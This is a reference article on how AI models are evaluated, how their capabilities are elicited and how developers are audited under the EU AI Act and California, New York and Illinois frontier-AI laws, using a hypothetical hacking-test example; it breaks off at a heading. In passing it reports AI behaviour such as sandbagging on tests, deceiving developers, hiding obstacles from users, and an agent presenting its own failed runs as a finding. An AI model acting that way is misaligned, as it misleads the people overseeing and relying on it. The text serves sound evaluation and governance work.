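# Model evaluations, capability elicitation and third-party audits in testing regulated AI models

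## What evaluations, capability elicitation and audits are, and how they differ

Model evaluations, capability elicitation and third-party audits are three ways to find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do and whether its developer is handling the risks properly. An evaluation is a structured test of the model. Capability elicitation is the technical work of bringing out the model's full ability so that the test does not understate it. A third-party audit is an independent check of the developer's claims and conduct against stated criteria. The European Union and several US states now require developers of the most capable models to assess them for serious risks, and these practices supply the evidence for those assessments.

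*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties nonprofit, observed that people often use auditing, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, and warned that the terms risk losing their meaning. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying by outsiders under the single heading of third-party assessment. That grouping is adequate for a policy debate but less useful to an official who has to decide what a particular document proves.

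### The model and the rules around it

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of work, from writing code to answering questions about chemistry, and that other companies can build into their own products. The developer is the company that trains the model and is legally responsible for it. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Some developers publish the weights, while others keep them private and let customers send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API).

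Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model better at a job and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. A scaffold is software around the model that supplies tools, memory and repeated steps without changing the weights. With a scaffold, a model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

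A model usually has several versions. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, notes that these versions may differ in their fine-tuning, tools and safeguards. A test score therefore applies only to the version and setup tested.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable models sets out how it will assess and respond to severe risks. It typically contains capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes these thresholds as testable abilities that point to severe risk and should trigger action. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 is an early example of a safety framework. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing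 AI agents, reports that the policy defines catastrophic risk as devastation, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

A hypothetical developer's framework sets a threshold for hacking. If a new model can break into at least 20 of 40 practice networks, the developer must add stronger safeguards before release.

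### Evaluation: what the model did

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines model evaluation as the empirical assessment of a model's properties. It divides evaluations for severe risks into two kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do, such as resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. The two need separate scores because a model may be able to deceive people but rarely do so. As a rule of thumb, the paper proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves.

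In an evaluation at the invented company, staff give the model a scaffold with common hacking tools and allow it one attempt at each of the 40 networks. It breaks into 11. The full result includes this count along with the model version, the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the rule for deciding what counts as a break-in, because changing any of these may change the count.

Evaluations take several forms. The AI Security Institute uses question sets that software grades, and longer tasks in which a model working as an agent must find a "flag" hidden in a computer system. It also has experts probe models in conversation, and runs trials that compare people helped by a model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

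The European Commission's chapter separates internal validity, which is whether a result is accurate within the test setting, from external validity, which is whether it is a fair guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the company counted its 11 break-ins correctly, but the practice networks had no defenders watching them. The count would have internal validity, but it would be a weak forecast of attacks on a guarded bank.

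### Capability elicitation: whether the model could do more

Eleven is below the company's threshold of 20, but the model had only one attempt at each network, and a real attacker would be unlikely to stop after one. A second team at the company allows ten attempts, improves the scaffold and uses a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse. The model then breaks into 23 networks, which is above the threshold.

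The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test measured and the ability better methods could bring out. Here the team found a gap of 12 networks, or 30 percentage points. The full gap may be larger, because someone may later find a better method.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on safety measures for artificial general intelligence, says that an evaluation score should reflect what the model could likely do after as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation as a motivated bad actor would put in. It warns that if a developer releases a model widely after weak elicitation, someone may later discover a technique which shows that the safeguards were insufficient all along. It adds that active elicitation helps to catch a model that someone has altered to fail the tests while keeping the ability.

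According to the same paper, elicitation has no natural end because there will always be some way to improve the score. Testers could use more resources than any plausible attacker, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. It leaves open how much effort is right. The European Commission's chapter sets a minimum, under which testers should match both the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers and the tools and scaffolds that the model will probably have in use.

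Elicitation can also overstate a model's capabilities. If a team tunes its prompts and scaffold on the same 40 networks it uses for the final count, the score will partly reflect how well the setup fits those networks. The AI Security Institute uses separate tasks for elicitation and testing to avoid this, a standard precaution in machine learning. Even so, it said of its early work that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have come close to the limit of a model's capabilities.

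### Audit: whether the developer's claims and conduct hold up

An audit studies the company rather than the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims. The auditor then gives assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate, that it meets applicable standards, or both. This includes verification, which means confirming that a specific statement is true, such as the reported amount of computation used in training.

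An auditor at the invented company would want to know whether staff tested the same version that customers received, who saw the score of 23 and when, and whether the company added the safeguards that its framework requires at a score of 20. If the company's report to the regulator gives the score as 11 but the test logs contain both numbers, the auditor can reach a damaging conclusion from the paperwork alone.

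All of this requires criteria, which may come from the law, industry practice or the developer's own framework. Brundage and colleagues point out that relying only on the developer's own claims is weak, since confirming a claim as vague as "we thought about safety before deploying this system" is worth very little. They also want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because a careful study of one model can miss risks from poor security or from models the company uses only internally. Audits differ in how much a reader must take on trust, and the same group has proposed a scale of assurance levels to express this.

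They use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it, so an audit includes evaluation by definition. The narrower sense of the word, a structured test of a model, distinguishes evaluations from audits.

| Practice | Question answered | Object examined | Who does it | What it produces | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What did the model do under these conditions? | One version of a model, with particular tools and settings | The developer's staff, an external evaluator or a government institute | Scores, records of the model's actions and a description of the test conditions | That the model could do no more, or that it will behave the same way in use |
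| Capability elicitation | Could it do more? | The same model with better prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning, or more attempts | Normally the team that runs the evaluation | A higher score, or a record of serious attempts that failed to raise it | That no better method exists |
| Third-party audit | Are the developer's claims and conduct what the criteria require? | The developer: its statements, records, decisions and practices, and its models where relevant | A qualified party independent of the developer | A reasoned conclusion against named criteria | That the criteria are good enough, or that the model is safe |

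### How the three fit together

Elicitation is part of good evaluation and is seldom done on its own. The European Commission's chapter lists it among the requirements for rigorous testing, along with validity and reproducibility. A test without serious elicitation is still an evaluation, but a low score on it gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

An audit and an evaluation can each take place without the other. An auditor who doubts a score may commission new tests, but one checking whether the board approved a release may not need any. Staff run most evaluations during development, without an auditor, to see how training is going.

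An evaluation does not become an audit just because an outsider runs it. If an independent laboratory repeats the hacking test through the company's API and also counts 11, it has confirmed that number, but it has not seen the second team's logs or assessed whether the company followed its framework. The AI Security Institute lists checking companies' claims among the main benefits of outside testing, but it also judged the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

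Bogen usefully treats the scope of an inquiry and the independence of the inquirer as separate scales. A company can examine itself on a narrow question, and a fully independent group can explore broadly with no fixed criteria. The term "third-party" describes who did the work. For the strongest form of independence, the European Commission's chapter requires an outside evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and to reach its conclusions free from the developer's control.

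### Benchmarks, red-teaming and conformity assessment

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare models. It is a tool used in evaluation. Benchmarks are cheap to run, easy to repeat and good at detecting common kinds of failure. They are less reliable for rare failures, because a limited number of tasks may not trigger them.

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 independent test prompts. If its true rate of harmful answers were one in 100, the chance of this result would be 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000, so the test is strong evidence against a rate that high. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance would be 99.9%, so the result would barely help distinguish the model from one that never gives a harmful answer.

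*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a formula for this boundary. By this formula, testing for harms that are ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts. Kaur checked eight sets of tests against the formula and found them large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make a model fail. Bogen notes that the term covers different jobs. A team looking for harms that nobody foresaw needs many kinds of people who are free to explore as they choose, whereas a team testing one safeguard needs specialists and perhaps a strict protocol. A red team that gets past a safeguard has shown that it can be bypassed, but has usually not measured how often it fails, because testers tend to try each scenario only once, as the AI Security Institute says of its own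 expert red-teaming.

Red-teaming by outsiders therefore does not replace outside evaluation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' frameworks on how they manage risk, scored one company 25% on third-party replication of its evaluations. The company had promised external red-teaming, but not that outsiders would run or audit its benchmarks or its studies of how much a model helps people with a task.

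A conformity assessment checks whether a product meets legal requirements, normally before it goes on sale. In the EU's AI Act, the term applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not to general-purpose models as such. Like an audit, a conformity assessment uses set criteria, but these come from the law, while an auditor may also hold a developer to voluntary promises. Bogen found that some people who call for AI audits want this kind of check against defined requirements, while others want evidence for enforcement or a court challenge.

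### Where the practices came from, and how "audit" became a loose word

AI auditing began with concern about unfair or faulty algorithms. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of that field, describes audits of products from hiring software to facial recognition. The field was still young, and Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, told the researchers that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point". In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues had proposed a framework for internal algorithmic auditing, which did not define an audit as independent of the company. Instead, the company's own auditors would examine a system throughout its development.

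In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Mökander and colleagues adapted the idea to large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots. They proposed three layers of auditing. Governance audits examine the developer's processes, model audits examine how the model itself performs, and application audits examine how products built on it perform. They argue that the layers give effective assurance only in combination. A model audit looks much like an evaluation, which is one source of the current confusion between the two terms.

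Testing for catastrophic risks developed largely separately from this work. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups argued that developers, who already measured bias, toxicity and truthfulness, should add tests for risks of harms such as tens of thousands of deaths. Outside testing had just started. ARC Evals, a group at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 for the ability to gather resources and copy itself without human help.

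Governments followed within months. The UK institute has built its testing team since November 2023 and has begun joint testing with a new US counterpart. In its first year or so, it published results on four large language models and tested several others before release. Companies and academics also widened the range of tests. *ANCHOR* cites a 2024 study in which Phuong and colleagues evaluated Google's Gemini models in five areas, including cybersecurity and persuasion.

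The two traditions used the word "audit" differently. Shevlane and colleagues used "external model audit" to mean an independent party's evaluation of a model that informs a judgement about whether it is safe to release, and they cited ARC Evals as an example. A reader who knows audits from accounting would assume that ARC Evals had checked how OpenAI trained GPT-4, who approved its release and whether the company kept its own safety rules. In fact, ARC Evals had tested what the model could do. Its findings were useful, but they gave no assurance about OpenAI's conduct.

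The meaning of "audit" still varies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) defines AI audits as "structured evaluations" of how well models and methods meet specific aims. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for the combination of technology and process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive to many people. The full title of *ANCHOR* refers to "automated alignment auditing" of AI agents.

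Brundage and colleagues set a stricter standard for frontier AI auditing: auditors must have deep access to non-public information and check the developer's practices as well as its models. Frontier AI auditing did not yet exist by that standard in December 2025, although they counted a few early examples at the lowest of their four assurance levels. In one, METR (formerly ARC Evals) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

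## What the law requires developers to test and show

Four laws set the main duties to assess and disclose severe risks from general-purpose models: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The EU and California laws already apply, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU law requires developers to evaluate their models. The state laws mostly require them to publish a safety framework and follow it, and only Illinois also requires an audit.

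### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that covers testing and its results, among other duties. Developers whose models carry "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

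Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Engineers often estimate the total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

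A developer can make this calculation before training starts. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will. It may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that meet it. The presumption applies regardless of the developer's revenue.

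Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate the model, including through documented adversarial testing such as red-teaming. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

Of the practices in this reference, Article 55 names only evaluation, which it requires developers to perform "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It does not mention capability elicitation, but a developer that gave its model one attempt at each task with a poor scaffold would struggle to meet that standard. The Article does not require developers to hire an auditor.

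The Code of Practice turns these short clauses into practical instructions. It is voluntary, but a developer may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that complies with a harmonised standard would be legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. A developer that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

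Signatories to the code's safety and security chapter must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter requires developers to perform elicitation and to send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It also calls for external evaluators in many cases.

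The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although models on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

### Three state laws from one template

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a core template, and long passages of the statutes match almost word for word. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. New York also passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the text with one much closer to California's. The governor signed the new version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial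 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

All three regulate "frontier models", which are broadly trained, adaptable models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for initial training and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model qualifies.

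The state threshold is part of a definition, while the EU's is a presumption. A developer therefore can't avoid the state laws by showing that its model is harmless, and state officials can't apply them to a dangerous model trained with less computation than the threshold.

Only a "large frontier developer" must publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

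A start-up with revenue of $80 million that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It does not have to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk. If it fails to publish the short report, the main penalty clauses in all three laws do not apply, because they cover only large developers. The California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that it may then need to pass further legislation.

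| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework must contain | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty under the main clause | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
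| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The three laws use the same definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in a company's share value does not count. The model must also be doing one of these things:

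- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition in these laws excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the laws' term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A trial of weapons assistance should therefore compare people who use the model with people who have books and search engines. If the comparison group used a rival chatbot instead, the trial could understate the help that counts under these laws.

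The cyberattack clause covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight, so a test in which the model works alone fits it better than one measuring how much the model helps a skilled hacker who directs each step. The harm must also arise from a single incident, so thousands of separate small frauds would probably fall outside the definition, however much money they took in total. The EU's definition of systemic risk has no such casualty or damage figures and is not limited to single incidents.

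### What the state laws make developers disclose

A large developer's framework must cover its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of third parties, its cybersecurity and the risks from using its models internally. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much third-party evaluators took part. In Illinois, these summaries must be machine-readable. The developer must also send a state office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

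The developer must explain how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and must then summarise the assessments it conducted under its framework, but the statutes do not directly order it to run an evaluation. If the framework contains no hacking test, the statutes do not separately require one. They also do not require capability elicitation. The word "elicit" appears only in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer but excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

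The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess risks and mitigations. The California and New York laws set no minimum amount of third-party work, but Illinois explicitly requires an audit.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a bargain in which developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The statute provides more for the developers' part of this bargain than for the government's. California officials receive incident reports and confidential summaries, and the law protects employees who report dangers or violations, but SB 53 gives the state no express power to test a model and does not require an auditor to check the summaries. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its arrangements for evaluation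 and assessment.

### When the state duties begin

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's duties begin on January 1, 2027. Large developers must also register with the state by that date, and the office responsible had opened registration by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office can write rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting or publication requirements.

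The Illinois dates need more care, because the Act takes effect a year before two of its main duties. The Illinois General Assembly set them as follows:

- From January 1, 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the state, identifying the company, its owners and its contacts.
- The clauses on transparency reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries and false statements have no starting date of their own, so they begin with the Act on January 1, 2027.
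- From January 1, 2028, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.
- The duty to retain an independent auditor each year also starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later.

In 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarise the assessments it conducted under its framework, even though Illinois will not yet require it to have a framework. This may matter little, since a company that meets the same thresholds in California should already have published one.

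### Why a good test result does not satisfy every duty

Different duties in these laws require different evidence, as the earlier example of a hypothetical company illustrates. Its first team counted 11 break-ins, and its second team counted 23 by making more attempts and using better elicitation. The company's framework requires stronger safeguards at 20 break-ins.

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires the company to evaluate its model. The company complies by showing what it tested and how well it tested it, whether the score was high or low. It needs the protocol, the model version, the logs, and reasons for regarding its methods as state of the art. The first team's work would be thin evidence on its own, and the second team's work makes the company's case much stronger, even though its findings were more worrying.

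Section 22757.12(a) of SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The score of 23 therefore has consequences, and to show that it complied, the company needs evidence that the test doesn't provide: the version of the framework that applied on the day, records of when managers learned of the result, and proof that the stronger safeguards were in place at the point the framework required. An audit could settle these questions, but running the hacking test again would not.

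The weakness of this kind of duty is that the developer writes the commitments it must keep. If the company had set its threshold at 30 networks, a score of 23 would have triggered nothing. If the framework does not specify the number of attempts, the company's lawyers can argue that 11 is the relevant score. New York's requirement for detail may discourage such vagueness, but the developer still chooses the threshold.

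The company could also raise the threshold after seeing the result. All three laws allow a developer to change its framework without a regulator's prior approval, as long as it publishes any material modification and a justification within 30 days. This requirement deters such changes somewhat, since a company that raised its threshold from 20 to 30 just after scoring 23 would have to explain why in public.

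The ban on materially false or misleading statements closes part of the gap. A company that published the score of 11 and hid the 23 could be in breach even if its framework was very vague. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. If the company had made a serious effort at elicitation, reported the best score it could get, and then saw an outsider reach 30 with a new method, its records would help it claim this exemption. A company that had made little effort would have a weaker claim.

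A duty to keep risk acceptable goes further. The closest model-level clause is Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act, which requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The company could add every safeguard its framework requires and still fall short if attackers can easily get around them. It needs evidence of how well the safeguards hold, who can access the model, what those people could do with it and how bad the result would be. The score of 23 is only part of the evidence needed on one of these points.

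Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. Under the Code of Practice, signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the AI Office. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge that it meets those criteria.

The state laws contain no equivalent. New York came closest with the version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025, which barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment repealed that version, and the new text has no such prohibition. A developer that follows a weak framework and is honest about it can release a dangerous model without breaching the current Act, although it may still be liable under other laws.

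### Conformity assessment of high-risk systems

The AI Act takes a different approach to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. The requirements here apply to a finished system with a stated purpose. The conformity assessment covers areas such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The system's provider is responsible for meeting these requirements, even if it did not train the underlying model.

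Under Article 43, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Some biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. AI that forms part of an already regulated product, such as a medical device, generally goes through that product's existing procedure. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

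Article 9 requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable"; Article 55 does not use the word "acceptable". Providers must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit its intended purpose. Such testing is much easier for a hiring tool than for a general-purpose model. Testers know what the hiring tool is for, so they can check whether it ranks qualified applicants fairly, but they have no comparable list of intended tasks for a model that customers can put to thousands of uses.

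These requirements do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, postponed them. It entered into force on July 27, 2026 (Cooley, 2026). According to Leaseurope (2026), the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and those for systems embedded in products from August 2, 2028. The original date for embedded systems was August 2, 2027. Older copies of the Act contain the original dates. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the additions and deletions in the text.

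If a software company builds a hiring tool on a large general-purpose model, both sets of rules may apply. The model's developer already has to evaluate the model for systemic risks. From December 2027, the software company will have to assess the finished tool. It can't simply reuse the developer's results, because a test of whether the model can help make a weapon doesn't measure whether the tool treats applicants fairly.

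### Matching each duty to its evidence

| Duty | Law | Practice that can supply evidence | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | AI Act, Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluation, with serious elicitation | Reasons for regarding the methods as state of the art |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | AI Act, Article 55(1)(b) | Evaluation and elicitation, applied to both the model and its safeguards | Information on access and likely misuse, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
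| Comply with its own published framework | SB 53 and RAISE Act; SB 315 from 2028 | Audit | The framework in force at the time, decision records, and test scores where the framework sets thresholds |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments at release | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Evaluation for the content, audit for whether the summary matches the logs | Reasons for any redactions |
| Send summaries of assessments of risk from internal use | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Evaluation of the models that staff use | Records of how staff use them and what access the models have |
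| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Audit, with elicitation records to support a claim of good faith | Records of what the company knew when it made the statement |
| Retain an independent auditor every year | SB 315, from 2028 | Audit | Proof of the auditor's competence and independence |
| Show that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements | AI Act, Article 43, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Evaluation of the system for its intended purpose | Technical documentation, a quality management system and, in some cases, a notified body's assessment |

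## Designing and running an evaluation

Evaluators start by describing how a model could contribute to a harm. They identify the ability that would make the harm possible and build tasks that serve as a proxy for it. They then specify the model version and safeguards under test, run the tasks, score the results and state how uncertain the score is.

Suppose a second developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can solve 25 of 100 hacking tasks without human help. The developer's newest model solves 12. How strongly that score supports the conclusion that the model is below the threshold depends on how the evaluation was designed and run.

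### From a harm to a set of tasks

The European Commission's chapter requires risk modelling, which means specifying the pathways through which a risk might turn into harm. Many in the industry call this threat modelling. The AI Security Institute (AISI) said of its early work that it could not translate test results into risk assessments without threat modelling.

In the company's scenario, a criminal gang uses the model to lock a hospital group's computers and demand a ransom. The gang has to get into one machine, spread through the network, take over the administrators' accounts and encrypt the patient records. The company's security staff judge that gangs can already buy access to a machine and the encryption software, but still need a skilled person to spread through a network. They decide to measure how well the model can do that step, because a model that could do it would remove the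 gang's main obstacle. They also have the model work alone, which fits the state laws' clause on cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

The team can't try this on a real hospital, so it uses 100 tasks, each a small simulated network with a flag on a machine that the model can reach only by breaking into other machines. AISI found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was not enough to judge how much the model might help in others. The company therefore varies the software and the kinds of weakness across its tasks.

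A score also needs a baseline, such as how well people do on the same tasks. AISI lists several choices that affect a human baseline, including how much time people have, whether they can use the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard. The company pays junior security professionals to attempt its tasks, and on average they solve 25. It sets its threshold at that number, arguing that a gang with a model that could solve 25 tasks would no longer need to hire one of these people. Someone could dispute that argument, but a regulator can examine it, which wouldn't be possible if the company gave no reason for its threshold.

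### Four kinds of test

Teams can test for the same risk with question sets, agent tasks, trials with people or tests of the model's tendencies.

A question set is the cheapest type of evaluation. Software can grade multiple-choice answers instantly, but open-ended questions reveal more about what a model knows. To grade open-ended answers, AISI has experts write a marking guide for another model to use, and it calibrates that model against human experts' scores. Good answers show that a model has relevant knowledge, but not that it can act on it, and AISI advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

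Agent tasks resemble the real harm more closely because the model has to carry out a sequence of actions and recover from its mistakes. They are also easy to score when the goal is to capture a flag. Their weakness is that a practice network is usually smaller and tidier than a real one, and someone has usually deliberately built in a way to break in.

A trial that measures how much a model helps people is often called an uplift study. The team randomly gives some volunteers the model and others only existing tools, then compares how many in each group complete a task. This method suits harms in which a person does most of the work, such as making a weapon. The task must be harmless, so the value of the result depends on how closely the task resembles the dangerous one. AISI found these studies too slow and demanding to run for every risk.

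Tests of tendencies measure how often a model does something when it could do otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on two new models, covers dangerous capabilities separately from "blocker deception", in which a model doesn't tell the user about an obstacle to its work, such as a missing file. The measured rate applies to the situations tested, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere.

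| Kind of test | What a result can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Whether the model has relevant knowledge | Whether the model, or a person using it, could act on that knowledge |
| Agent task | Whether the model can carry out a chain of actions alone | Whether it would succeed in a larger or guarded setting |
| Uplift study | How much the model improves people's results over existing tools | How much it would help people with different skills, or with the real harmful task |
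| Test of tendencies | How often the model misbehaves in the chosen situations | How often it would misbehave in situations nobody thought to test |

AISI's early plan was to use quick tests to decide when to run more intensive ones. Automated tests took a few days, and a worrying or surprising result led to one or two weeks of work that included manual testing. Large jumps in capability could lead to several weeks of expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The plan saves effort, but it fails if the quick tests miss a dangerous ability. AISI treated the reliability of its quicker tiers as an open question.

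### Fixing the version and the safeguards

In the European Commission's chapter, "the model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, so a developer can't comply by testing only the safest one. The versions include the most advanced ones, the same ones with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

Testing a model with its safeguards off measures what it could do for someone who got around them or stole the weights. Developers also need to know whether the safeguards hold, so they test with them on. The chapter requires them to do this under attack, for example with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Mixing the two kinds of test makes the score misleading. If a filter blocked 30 of the company's 100 tasks and staff counted those as failures, they would mistake the filter's success for a lack of hacking skill in the model.

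AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a clear example of reporting whether safeguards were on during testing. The institute switched off the safeguards against hacking on three OpenAI models, and warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on.

A developer can also test one version of a model and release another. Suppose a company tests its model in September, trains it for three more weeks, adds a web search tool and releases it in October. The September score is for a model that no customer uses. To prevent this, the team can record the scaffold, the tools, the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's request) and a hash of the weights (a short code that changes if any weight changes). Before release, the team compares this record with the final product and repeats the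 test if anything important has changed.

The company tests its planned release version with the filters for hacking requests switched off and the training unchanged. It gives the model a simple scaffold and one attempt at each task. More attempts would probably raise the score, as the 40-network example showed.

### Running and scoring the tasks

Before the main run, the team writes down what counts as a success and how it will treat crashes, refusals and rule-breaking. If staff make these decisions after seeing the results, they may favour the company, even without meaning to.

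A short trial run helps find mistakes in the setup. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where they work. One task was to run a small experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the other models' output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. A human team can make the same mistake, and in a safety test it would make a dangerous model look weak.

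Under the European Commission's chapter, teams should therefore have the engineering support to look for software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. They should also have enough time, and the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

In the company's main run, the scoring software finds a correct flag in 14 of the 100 tasks. Staff then read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. In two of the 14, the model got the flag from a fault in the test software without breaking into anything. Under the rules the team wrote beforehand, these are failures, so the score is 12.

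### The uncertainty in 12 out of 100

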